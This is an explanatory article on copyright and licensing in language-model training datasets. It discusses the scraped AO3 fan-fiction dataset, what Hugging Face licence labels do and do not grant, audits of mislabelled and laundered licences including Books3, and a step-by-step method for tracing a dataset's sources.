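# Licences and copyright in language-model training datasets built from fan works, licensed media and web text

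## What rights a training dataset contains

The people who compile training datasets, the large collections of text used to train language models, rarely write the text themselves. They copy it from websites, books, subtitle files, wikis and fan archives, or merge collections that others have already copied. Someone owns the copyright in most of this text. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute their work, so anyone else generally needs a licence, meaning the owner's permission, or a legal exception. A dataset with millions of entries can have nearly as many copyright owners, and the person who built the collection and the site that hosted the text may also have claims.

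One such dataset came from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a free fan fiction archive run by the non-profit Organization for Transformative Works (OTW). In spring 2025, a user named nyuuzyou posted a copy of a large part of the archive on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes about 12.6 million works, which they gathered by going through every work number from 1 to 63,200,000 and keeping the works the public could open. Each entry contains a story's full text and title, the author's username, and labels such as fandom, characters, relationships and content rating. Hugging Face later disabled access in response to a takedown notice, a formal request that a host remove material said to infringe copyright.

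Suppose a developer wants to train a model on one entry from those files, a story by a pseudonymous writer about the characters of a television series. The writer, the owner of the series, nyuuzyou and OTW might each have a claim. These claims rest on different bodies of law and cover different parts of the entry.

### The layers in one entry

The writer owns the story. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, copyright in the United States exists automatically from the moment an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, without registration or a copyright notice. Posting the story publicly does not give up any of the writer's rights. Developers often describe scraped text as "publicly available", but the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a study of AI training issued in a pre-publication version in May 2025, warns that the phrase may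 mean only that the text is on the internet. The owner of a US work must apply to register it before suing, and only prompt registration makes statutory damages available, which a court can award without proof of loss. A hobby writer who never registered still fully owns the story but is in a weaker position to enforce the copyright.

A work enters the public domain when its copyright expires, and anyone may then use it without permission. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years if they write under their own name. For a pseudonymous work, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever is shorter. A story first published under a username in 2015 would ordinarily stay in copyright until the end of 2110.

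The owner of the television series may also hold rights in the story. A derivative work is a new work that recasts, transforms or adapts an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and the owner of the existing work has the right to make or authorise one. Even an authorised adaptation has two owners. The first owner keeps the copyright in whatever elements the new work takes from the old, according to the Ninth Circuit's *17.15 Copyright Interests*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states. Whether a fan story needs the series owner's permission is disputed. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) takes the position that a story that adds enough of its own needs no permission, but a translation or audio recording of somebody else's story does. A Spanish translation of the story in the example could therefore involve rights held by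 the translator, the writer and the series owner.

The compiler usually holds the narrowest rights in a dataset. Section 103 of the US copyright statute (govinfo, *Title 17*) limits the copyright in a compilation to the material its author contributed and leaves the status of older material unchanged. Choosing and arranging existing material counts as a contribution if it is original. *A Primer for Applying and Interpreting Licenses for Research Data and Code* (Chinn, Murray and Wink, 2024) gives the example of a list of every pizza restaurant in New York, which probably has no copyright, though a list ranking the restaurants by quality might. By that test nyuuzyou's claim looks weak, because taking every work that opens, in numerical order, involves little choice. A compiler who had written a summary of each story would own the copyright in the summaries.

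Section 103 also denies protection to any part of a compilation or derivative work that uses earlier material unlawfully. The House committee's report, printed with the section on govinfo, gives two examples. Nobody can hold copyright in an unauthorised translation of a novel, but the owner of a poetry anthology can sue someone who copies the whole book even if one poem was included without permission. The committee added that copying without consent may still be lawful, for instance as fair use, in which case the new work keeps its protection. Much of a fan writer's own copyright may therefore depend on the same fair use question as the series owner's complaint.

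European Union law gives database makers a right that United States law does not. Under a 1996 directive, anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for fifteen years, even if the arrangement shows no originality. This right exists alongside any copyright in the contents. Ordinarily only makers based in the EU qualify, so OTW, an American organisation, probably has no such right in AO3, though a European company that had spent years building a comparable archive might.

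In AO3's *Terms of Service*, in force since November 2024, OTW disclaims any ownership of the stories. Anyone who reads the site agrees to its rules, including one against scraping content "in order to commercialize it". These rules are contract terms between the site and its visitors, and they bind differently from copyright.

### What a licence can grant

A licence gives permission to use a work in certain ways, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author, charging nothing, or passing the work on under the same terms. Without a licence, the owner keeps full control. Chinn and colleagues note that a dataset creator who attaches no licence claims full copyright, and that researchers then cannot tell how they may reuse the data.

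Nobody can license rights they do not hold. In the AO3 example, a writer who posts a story gives OTW a non-exclusive licence to make it available. This covers copying and displaying the story, and changing it only in how it appears on the screen. The licence ends within a reasonable time after the story leaves the site. It does not let OTW authorise a dataset, and nyuuzyou had no grant from the writers at all. If nyuuzyou had put an MIT licence on the files, one of the most generous in common use, it would have covered only what nyuuzyou contributed, not the stories. AO3's terms of service carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse them for any purpose with credit, but that licence covers only the text of the terms, not anything users have posted.

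Ownership also came up in the dispute over the takedown. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in a fan-run wiki, one defender of the dataset called the notices unfounded because OTW does not own the stories. That premise is correct, and US law requires such a notice to come from the owner or someone authorised to act for the owner. But the defender conceded that each writer could send a notice, and argued fair use instead.

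In the United States, a copyright holder can grant a non-exclusive licence without a written agreement, so a line in an author's note may be enough. What the licence permits depends on the author's wording. AO3's guidance gives the example of a writer who lets anyone translate or record a story but forbids reposting it. That permission would give a dataset compiler little basis for including the story.

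### Six acts, six answers

Building and releasing a model involves several acts, and each can need its own permission. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* that the licences on common AI datasets typically granted a right to "use" the data without defining use, which left people unsure what they could do with the data after downloading it.

| Act | What happens to the story | US rights at stake |
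|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Someone downloads it from the archive or from a dataset host | Copying |
| Storing and preparing | Copies multiply across drives, formats and filtered subsets; software may trim or rewrite the text | Copying; adaptation if the text changes |
| Training | The system copies it to fast storage and loads it in batches | Copying |
| Publishing the dataset | Other people can download the full text | Copying and distribution |
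| Publishing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Each download duplicates any passage the model has memorised | Copying and distribution; perhaps adaptation |
| Producing outputs | The model may generate text that matches or closely follows it | Copying and adaptation; perhaps distribution or display |

The first two rows are the least controversial. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works "clearly" involves the right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute the point. Deleting the files after training does not undo the copying. Cleaning software that strips out authors' names may also break a separate rule against removing copyright information, though the AO3 files kept the usernames. Everyone who downloads a ready-made dataset makes a new copy too, so a developer who took the stories from Hugging Face cannot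 rely on the fact that someone else scraped them.

It is harder to say whether training itself makes a copy, because a batch of text may sit in memory only briefly and US law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to work with it. Another found none where a buffer held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. The Copyright Office thought the answer would depend on the hardware and software. The question may matter little in practice, since the developer will almost always have made a more durable copy beforehand.

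The sharpest dispute is over whether a model's weights contain copies of its training text. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of that text closely or word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The US Copyright Office reasoned that when a model does this without the user supplying the words, the words must exist in some form in the weights, much as a compressed image file stores a picture as a list of numbers. On that view, anyone who copies the weights copies the memorised passages, even if they had no part in training. Opponents reply that a model keeps only abstractions. One advocacy group, Public Knowledge, noted that an image generator's weights took up 4 gigabytes, while its training images took up some 80,000. The model therefore cannot store everything, but it could still store a few hundred works that appeared repeatedly in the data, and those are the ones an owner would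 sue over. A federal judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called the theory that a language model is itself an infringing derivative work "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the model could output copies of their books.

Permission for one use of a work may not cover another. A writer may allow a university to train on a story but forbid it to post the text. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* excused the training but not the collection of a library of pirated books. Publishing is also the hardest act to reverse. According to Fanlore, after the notices arrived, nyuuzyou put the files on a Chinese hosting site, which removed them within hours, and on a personal website, which did not.

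### Acting without permission

Fair use, one of the two kinds of copyright exception that matter most, is a US defence that allows some unlicensed copying. A court judges it case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Because fair use is a defence, a developer who relies on it can be certain that it applies only once a court rules.

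The text and data mining exception is a statutory permission to copy works for automated analysis. EU law has two versions. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. The other lets anyone else mine such works unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right in a suitable form. Both versions cover the copying that mining requires, but not publishing the collection afterwards. Copyright is national law, so a developer who copies a story in California can be subject to different rules from one who copies it in Germany.

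Neither exception settles a claim for breach of contract, which is separate from infringement. A site can hold visitors to its terms even when the text on the page is in the public domain, provided they agreed to those terms. Kim notes in *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright* that courts have enforced terms of service that almost nobody reads, if the site presented them properly. Some US courts, however, have held that copyright law displaces such claims over copying. Chinn and colleagues warn that a library that gives up fair use in a licence agreement can no longer rely on it for that dataset. A contract generally binds only those who entered into it, so a developer who found the AO3 files on Hugging Face and never visited AO3 has probably not breached any contract with OTW, though the writers' copyright still applies.

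The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) states in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it makes no exceptions to its technical limits for dataset builders, but has no policy against responsible collection by academic researchers. This position concerns access to the site. It cannot waive the writers' rights because OTW never had them.

### The order of decisions

Benjamin and colleagues ask three questions about any dataset: where the data came from, whether the proposed use is allowed, and what obligations follow. To answer them, a developer first reads the dataset's licence label to establish what it covers and who granted it. The next step is to trace the collection back to the underlying works, because the person who attached the label can license only the rights they hold. The developer then compares any non-commercial, share-alike or research-only terms with each planned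 act. Material with no usable permission has to be judged by its kind, since fan fiction, film subtitles and crawled web pages have different owners, who are not equally likely to give permission. If permission is still missing, the developer can rely on an exception or train without the material. The last step is to decide separately whether to release the dataset, the weights and the outputs.

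## What a licence label tells you, and what "unknown" means

A licence label is the short tag that a hosting site shows beside a dataset, such as "mit" or "cc-by-nc-4.0". On Hugging Face, the uploader can set it in a block of settings at the top of the dataset's README file, which the site displays as the dataset's "card". Hugging Face's *Licenses* page lists about 70 tags, most of them for well-known software and Creative Commons licences, plus "unknown" and "other". The uploader can also leave the field empty. The label is the uploader's own claim, and the uploader may hold few or no rights to the files.

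| Licence field | What the developer learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The uploader named no licence here | Any permission, unless the card's text, a file or a paper gives one |
| "unknown" | The uploader does not know the terms, or does not state them | Any permission, and probably anyone to ask |
| "other" | The uploader has terms in mind that are not on the site's list | The terms themselves |
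| A named licence | The uploader claims that these standard terms apply | Proof that the uploader could grant them, and for which parts of the data |

Hugging Face asks anyone who picks "other" to name the licence and add its terms in a file called LICENSE. Those terms may be generous or strict, so the developer has to read them. Often the developer has to find them first. In the forum thread *Licenses of type "other" in the models of the Hub*, a user asked how to find the terms behind the tag and whether to check the original project's GitHub page. The only reply said Hugging Face was thinking of improving this. An "other" tag whose terms nobody can find is no more useful to a developer than an empty field, and both count as an unknown licence, meaning that there is no identifiable grant of permission.

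Some named tags are nearly as vague as "unknown". The tag "cc", for example, covers the whole Creative Commons family, which includes licences that allow commercial use and licences that forbid it. A company could not tell from this tag whether it may use the data.

### What silence means

An empty licence field gives no permission, because an owner who says nothing keeps every right. According to Choose License's *No License*, part of GitHub's guide for programmers, anyone who copies, modifies or distributes unlicensed work risks "take-downs, shake-downs, or litigation". *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* (Gupta, 2025) gives researchers the same warning about AI models.

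In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of training datasets by lawyers and machine-learning researchers, Mahari, Chen and colleagues argue that the creator of a dataset with no licence has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on their country and how much risk they accept. This is a reasonable guess about who will sue, since a compiler who published a dataset for machine learning and set no terms probably does not mind people training on it. But it is weak as a statement of copyright law, because the owner's exclusive rights do not depend on setting conditions. It also fits poorly with the paper's argument that fair use is less likely to cover annotated datasets because their creators made them for training models. The compiler's tolerance also does not bind the owners of the stories, pages or pictures in the dataset.

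Gupta advises asking the creator when a licence is missing, and someone did so in the forum thread *Use of unlicensed HF datasets*. A hackathon team had added their own annotations to public image datasets and used them to train a robot's vision system to find rubber ducks. When choosing a licence to publish the result, they noticed that the original datasets had none. One uploader replied that the pictures came from random places on the internet. They had made the dataset public so that people could train on it, "but obviously the images themselves do not belong to me." The uploader therefore could not license the pictures, though they were happy for anyone to use them.

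### What the host's terms add

A dataset host's terms give users some rights even when the licence field is empty. Hugging Face's terms date from 15 September 2022, and ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found that version still in place on 21 October 2026. Under these terms, anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use, reproduce, distribute and adapt their content "through our Services and functionalities".

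On a narrow reading, use "through" the company's services covers only what people do on the site itself, such as viewing a dataset, copying it to another account or running a hosted tool on it. A wider reading is arguable because the company lists its open-source software among its services, including the Datasets library that many developers use to download data. Someone who loads a dataset with that library and trains on it might be acting "through" a service. ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Irrevocable User License* (2026) takes the clause to reach beyond the platform. The terms define "Services" at length but don't define "through", so a company that needs certainty cannot get it from this clause.

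However broadly a licence is read, uploaders can license only their own rights. They promise Hugging Face that they own what they post or otherwise have the right to post it. If the promise is false, a user who relied on it still has no licence from the real owner. Hugging Face gives no warranty that content is free of infringement, and users download other people's files at their own risk. It also caps its liability at $50 where the service was free.

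Under the terms, a "reasonable and customary" licence noted on content is meant to keep applying, and neither the site nor the user may remove the reference to it. It would therefore be hard to argue that the general grant lets a company ignore a non-commercial label.

Under GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, the owner of a public repository lets other users view it and "fork" it, which means copying it to their own account on the site. Users need a licence from the owner to do anything more. GitHub and its affiliates, however, may train AI models on what users post publicly. GitHub may therefore have the uploader's permission to train on an unlicensed dataset when a visitor who downloads the same files does not.

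### How often labels are missing or wrong

The 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues was the first large check of dataset labels against their origins. It covered 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, all used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model on examples of the behaviour developers want. For each dataset, annotators gathered licence statements from the accompanying paper, Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to their code and data). They accepted a licence only if the dataset's creators had applied it to the data, not just to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they recorded the strictest.

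On the three sites, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence. The annotators got this down to 31% by looking further. The results for Hugging Face show what each kind of label was worth:

| What the annotators found | Datasets | Hugging Face label: commercial use allowed | Hugging Face label: none | Hugging Face label: non-commercial or academic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
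| No licence anywhere | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial | 352 | 113 | 152 | 87 |
| Academic use only | 80 | 9 | 65 | 6 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 1,289 | 107 |

The annotators found a licence elsewhere for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had no licence label on Hugging Face, and most of those licences allowed commercial use. A developer who skips every unlabelled dataset will therefore miss a lot of usable data.

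The annotators could confirm 176 of the 462 labels that allowed commercial use. For another 164, they found no licence from the creators, and for the remaining 122, the creators had limited the data to non-commercial or academic use. Counting every kind of mismatch, 54% of the datasets that had a label on Hugging Face belonged in a different category. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often applied the licence on a project's code to the data.

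Mahari and colleagues also report that labels were too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include datasets where the site showed no licence and the annotators found a restrictive one. The auditors also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms are a contract, and the auditors acknowledge that they may not bind people who never agreed to them. The figures are for the sites as they were in 2023, before anyone had published a check on this scale.

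*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of the sources their content came from. Only 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets had non-commercial licences. But measured by quantity of content, 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video came from at least one source with some non-commercial restriction. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence did not match the terms of its sources.

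The text in this audit was again for fine-tuning and related later stages of training, and much of the restriction on it came from the terms of OpenAI and other companies whose models had generated the examples. For speech and video, the restrictions came mostly from websites and social media. Many of these terms are contracts, not copyright licences, and Longpre and colleagues leave open how far a developer must follow them. The 99.8% figure therefore does not mean that nearly all text training data infringes copyright. The audit does establish that a dataset's own licence is a poor guide to the terms on its contents.

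### What happens to a label downstream

Developers build models from datasets and applications from models, and at each step somebody chooses a new label. Licence laundering is the loss or replacement of a work's original terms in this process. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often it happens. They linked datasets on Hugging Face to the models that list them as training data, and linked those models to GitHub projects whose code loads them. This gave 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,120 datasets and 24,076 applications. They grouped the labels by what the licences require.

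In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had an unknown licence. In 88.8% of the chains where the dataset had no known licence, the model had a definite one, so the missing licence often couldn't be seen from the model's label. For example, the popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared sources are unlicensed datasets.

The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a definite licence appeared at the model stage. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models, 208 of which carried a licence of their own. Because one popular dataset can be the starting point of thousands of chains, the 62.3% figure measures how often users meet an unknown licence somewhere upstream, not the share of datasets that lack a licence.

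Known licences changed too. In the 87,639 chains where all three items had a recognised licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any use if people keep the notices. Every group of licences with heavier obligations reached the application in fewer than 7% of chains. Share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same licence, did so in 739 of 15,678 chains. None of the 89 models built on the wukong100m dataset kept its ban on commercial use and adaptations.

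Developers put permissive labels on most things, so the 95.1% would be high even if nobody checked upstream licences, and it isn't evidence that people take care to preserve permissive ones. When a dataset had a copyleft licence, the software world's stricter form of share-alike, 93.1% of the links to models still ended in a permissive label.

The study also tracks labels, not legal duties. If training a model does not create an adaptation of its data, which courts have yet to settle, a model trained on share-alike text may not have to carry the licence, in which case dropping the label breaks no rule. Similarly, at the application step, a program that downloads a model by name when it runs may contain no copy of that model, so an MIT licence on the program covers the program's code and does not relabel the model. Some of what Jewitt and colleagues count as laundering is probably lawful,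 but a developer who sees only the last label cannot tell which cases those are.

Chains can be traced only through the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data. These models may handle licences better or worse than the others, and Jewitt and colleagues do not guess which. They also counted every "other" label as unknown, because reading the custom terms one by one would have taken too long. Some of those datasets have valid licences, so the 62.3% may be too high.

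### Does a missing licence file cancel the permission?

In an earlier paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same research group checked whether datasets with permissive labels include the licences they name (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). They used ScanCode, an automated tool, to search 1,015 datasets labelled with the common software licences MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause for the full licence text and a copyright notice naming an owner. ScanCode found the text in 36 datasets (3.5%). Only 23 (2.3%) had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. Large organisations did no better, with both present in seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers.

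The tool looked only at files with likely names, but a check against full scans suggests that it missed very little in datasets. Jewitt and colleagues call the gap "permissive washing" and argue that the permission and its conditions are in the licence text. Without the text, they say, the scope of the grant is ambiguous, and ordinary copyright may apply to reuse. They add that they are not lawyers.

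This argument confuses granting a licence with complying with one. In the United States a non-exclusive licence needs no written agreement, so an owner who picks "mit" from a menu has given good evidence of permission, and anyone can look up the standard text. The host sites appear to work on the same assumption. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* notes that some projects state their licence only in the README, and recommends a separate file as best practice. Jewitt and colleagues read Hugging Face's documentation as requiring a licence file, but the instruction to add one appears there only for the tag "other". None of this is a court ruling, but it would be surprising if an owner who had chosen the MIT tag could later sue a user because the owner forgot to attach the text.

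A missing licence file makes compliance harder. Permissive licences require people who pass on copies to include the licence text and the copyright notice. A redistributor can add the standard text, but cannot make up a notice if the repository never names an owner. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 US case that treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. They also cite, in their laundering study, a 2023 Milan judgment in which breaking the terms of a BSD licence turned commercial distribution into infringement. Both cases concern people who distributed software without meeting the licence conditions, so they do not show that an owner who omits the file has given no permission.

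The claim that a missing licence file voids a permissive grant looks too strong, at least in the United States, when the person who chose the label owns the material. But Jewitt and colleagues cite no decision about a bare tag in a website's settings, and other countries may require more than US law does. A tag such as "bsd" covers a family of licences with different conditions, so the user has to guess which one applies. Mahari and colleagues point out that most of these licences were written for software, so it is unclear how terms about "derivative" works apply to a trained model. Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by confirming who applied the label and saving a copy of the page, since, as Gupta notes, licence terms sometimes change later.

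### Books3: a clear label with nothing behind it

None of those precautions helps if the person who chose the label had no right to license the material. Books3 contained 196,640 books taken from Bibliotik, a pirate library. According to Jewitt and colleagues, it circulated under an MIT label although the books' rights holders had granted no permission. A developer who relied only on that label would have concluded that almost any use was allowed.

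Jewitt and colleagues name LLaMA, BloombergGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the models trained on Books3. Each came out under its developer's own terms, and nothing in those terms would have alerted a user to the pirated books. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the dataset's withdrawal, but this did not affect the copies and models that already existed. In July 2026 a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over its own pirated copies of books.

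Both 2026 studies would have missed this. If the compiler had added the full MIT text and a copyright line, Books3 would have joined the 2.3% of datasets that passed the check for licence files. In the laundering study, a dataset tagged MIT counts as having a known, permissive licence, and that licence would have counted as surviving if the model and the application were also labelled MIT. The 62.3% of chains with an unknown licence therefore leaves out datasets with definite but false labels. Nobody has measured how many there are, though the 2023 audit gives some idea, since it found no licence from the creators behind 164 of the 462 commercial labels on Hugging Face.

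### Why "research only" does not fix missing permission

Some compilers know that parts of their collection have no licence and try to make up for it by restricting use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, records an example from a dataset that combines several public sources. The compiler explains that some portions are under MIT or CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright, while others have "no explicit license" and may have restrictions on redistribution. The compiler therefore makes the dataset available "for research and non-commercial use only".

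The compiler cannot permit research use of the unlicensed portions, because that permission has to come from their owners, who have allowed neither research nor commercial use. A university that downloads the files therefore copies those portions without a licence, just as a company would. The university may have a better legal excuse, for instance under the EU's exception for scientific research, but that excuse would be equally available without the notice. The compiler is in no better position, since publishing the collection is the redistribution that the notice describes as possibly restricted.

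For the MIT and CC0 portions, the notice is stricter than the original terms. A company could get the same material from its original source and use it commercially. If it takes the files from this dataset instead, the compiler might try to enforce the restriction as a contract, or as a condition on using anything the compiler added, such as an original selection or new annotations.

The notice ends by inviting owners to ask for their material to be removed or credited differently. This may prevent some complaints, but it relies on owners to act when they may never learn that the dataset exists. An owner's silence, like an empty licence field, does not grant a licence. A developer who wanted to rely on permission alone would have to identify the records from the MIT and CC0 sources and drop the rest.

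## How to trace a dataset back to its sources

To keep only the usable records in a mixed collection, a developer has to know where each one came from. Tracing a dataset means following its chain of sources, or lineage, back to the underlying works. Most of the work is reading documentation in a fixed order and noting what is still missing.

### The steps in order

The first step is to identify the exact version of the dataset, because uploaders can change files, labels and descriptions after release. Hugging Face and GitHub store each change as a "commit", identified by a string called a hash. A developer should record the hash, the download date and a checksum for each file, which is a short string that changes if the file's contents do. For example, the Hugging Face page *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ONNX*, where KitsuMate publishes a repackaged model, gives both the hash of the original version and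 checksums for KitsuMate's own files. Licences can change too. Mahari and colleagues mention MPT-StoryTeller, a model whose developer revised its licence after release. Under many standard licences the owner cannot withdraw permission from people who already have a copy, but those people may need to show which terms applied when they got it.

The next step is to read everything the creators published about the dataset, including the card, licence file, paper, code repository and project page, and note where these sources conflict. Mahari and colleagues' annotators looked for one of three signs that a licence covered the data: the GitHub repository connected the licence to the data, the dataset's own creator had set the Hugging Face label, or the paper or a hosting page linked to a licence that the authors had given specifically to the dataset. It matters who set the label because anyone can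 upload a copy of someone else's dataset and choose its licence tag. When there were several licences, the annotators followed the strictest. This is a safe default, but it is too strict if the owner offers a choice of licences, since the user may then pick one.

The third step is to list the sources and repeat the process for each of them, then for their sources, and so on. The list should include more than other datasets. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, sort sources into six types:

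- existing datasets
- publishers of content, such as newspapers
- platforms for collecting or editing data, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk
- AI models that generated some of the text
- software, such as a translation service
- descriptions too vague to follow, such as "a collection of books gathered from websites"

The AI models and software used to make a dataset are easy to overlook because they are not data, but their terms can restrict what people do with the output. Papers also mention many datasets that were not used to build the one they describe. In *Tracing the Roots*, a study of how training datasets derive from one another, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) leave out benchmarks and datasets that a paper cites only for comparison. They also reject any source newer than the dataset supposedly built from it.

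For each source, the developer should check whether the person who set the licence had the right to grant it. If that person did not write the text, the terms on the original must allow them to redistribute it under the new licence. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "simple-wiki"* describes a collection of sentence pairs with an MIT tag. The sentences come from Wikipedia, whose contributors license their text on share-alike terms. The MIT tag therefore covers at most what the people who paired the sentences added, and the developer should record Wikipedia's terms for the text itself.

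The fifth step is to sort the sources by what their terms permit. Mahari and colleagues record whether each licence limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether it requires credit, and whether adaptations must carry the same licence. A developer should also note separately whether the terms allow training, publishing the text and publishing a model. Sources with no identifiable terms belong in a separate group, not with the permissive ones.

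If a source's terms are missing, you can write to its authors. It helps to name the version and say what you plan to do with it, and to ask where the text came from as well as which licence applies. If they agree, they can add the licence to the repository, where later users will find it too. If they don't answer, the source stays unresolved.

Anyone tracing a dataset should save dated copies of the dataset card, the licence text, the paper, the terms of any source websites and all correspondence as they go, and file them with the version hash. Web pages change or disappear, so a link may be useless when someone questions the decision two years later.

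The last step is to read a random sample of entries and check that they match the dataset's description. Li and colleagues found that Caco-1.3M, a collection for training models to reason, contains 37.95% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark called Omni-MATH. Its creators did not add the benchmark directly, but they included two other datasets that contained the problems. Li and colleagues were worried about inflated test scores, but text included this way is also still subject to its owner's copyright.

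A larger random sample is more likely to reveal an undeclared source. If the source supplies a fraction p of the entries, a sample of n entries misses it completely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 300 entries has about a 5% chance of missing a source that supplies 1% of the data, and about a 97% chance of missing one that supplies 0.01%. The reader also has to recognise the text, perhaps by searching the web for a few distinctive sentences. A sample can therefore expose a badly mislabelled dataset, but it cannot prove that a dataset contains only its declared sources.

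### What a mixture allows

Once each source has a set of permitted uses, the uses permitted for the whole mixture are those that every source permits:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Here Aᵢ is the set of uses that the terms on source i allow, and ∩ stands for the uses that two sets have in common. Adding a source can shrink A but never enlarge it. Duties accumulate, so a developer who merges 50 datasets that each require credit must credit all 50.

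Suppose a collection combines exam questions, short stories and forum posts, and that the non-commercial licence on the stories rules out commercial training.

| Source | Non-commercial training | Commercial training | Publishing the text free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions under MIT | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stories under a non-commercial licence | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
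| Forum posts with no licence | No permission found | No permission found | No permission found |

The questions and stories together allow non-commercial training and free publication. Adding the posts leaves no permitted use, even if they make up only ten entries in a million. If each record has a field naming its source, the developer can drop the posts and use the rest as the other two sources allow. If the compiler shuffled the records together without that field, the developer cannot separate them, and the unknown source leaves the whole file with no permitted use.

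Two sources can each have a clear licence and still leave no licence under which a text adapted from both may be published. An adaptation of a CC BY-SA 4.0 text must be open to commercial use, while an adaptation of a CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 text must not be. These share-alike terms apply to publishing adaptations, so the conflict does not by itself stop someone from training privately on both texts. Keeping the texts in separate files, each under its own licence, may also avoid the problem, because the files are then not an adaptation. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage collections usually face several conflicting share-alike licences with no clear way to reconcile them, and often overwrite the terms with stricter or looser ones.

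The rule covers only permission. If the set is empty, a developer cannot rely on licences for the whole mixture, but fair use or another exception may still allow the use.

### Tracing all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, which lets software find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,656 GitHub applications that use it. The model is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three others have share-alike terms.

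The nine unlicensed datasets alone leave no permitted uses. Their creators might supply terms if asked, but one refusal or unanswered message would still rule out every use. A developer who has only the finished model cannot drop a source without training a new model. Even if all nine creators agreed to any use, the share-alike terms would still matter if a court treated the model as an adaptation of its data.

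The list of 21 datasets also depends on the version of the page. In the commit history of Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, one change adds the training datasets, which earlier versions did not list, and a later one, from November 2022, fixes an error in the metadata.

The list is incomplete as well. The card's training table, which also appears in a user's copy on Hugging Face, has 32 rows. Endor Labs' *sentence transformers all minilm l6 v2*, a security company's page about the model, reproduces the 21 dataset tags. Three sources in the table are missing from the tags: Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018, captions from the COCO image collection, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The Reddit comments account for 726,484,430 of the 1,170,060,424 sentence pairs, or about 62%. A developer who traced only the tagged datasets would miss this source, the largest in the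 table. The developer would also need to trace the starting model, MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, which had its own training data.

Even the full table does not show which texts the model was trained on. The developers sampled the sources using weights set in a separate file, and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 pairs. Training therefore used at most about 102 million pairs, less than a tenth of the collection. A trace can establish that the developers used Reddit data, but not whether the model was trained on a particular comment.

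This does not show that the 1,656 applications infringe anyone's copyright. The model returns numbers, so it does not reproduce Reddit comments for its users, and whether model weights contain copies of training text is disputed. But the Apache-2.0 label is not evidence that the owners of the training text agreed to its use.

### What the tools cover

Mahari and colleagues' Data Provenance Explorer comes closest to a ready-made trace. For each dataset it lists the licences with links, the original text sources and the creators, and it marks datasets that contain output from OpenAI's models. Users can filter by licence condition and export a "Data Provenance Card", a kind of bibliography of the chosen datasets. The tool covers the fine-tuning collections from the 2023 audit, so it is little help with the web crawls and book collections that developers use for the first stage of training. A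 separate tool on MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance Explorers* page tracks websites' stated preferences about how their data is used.

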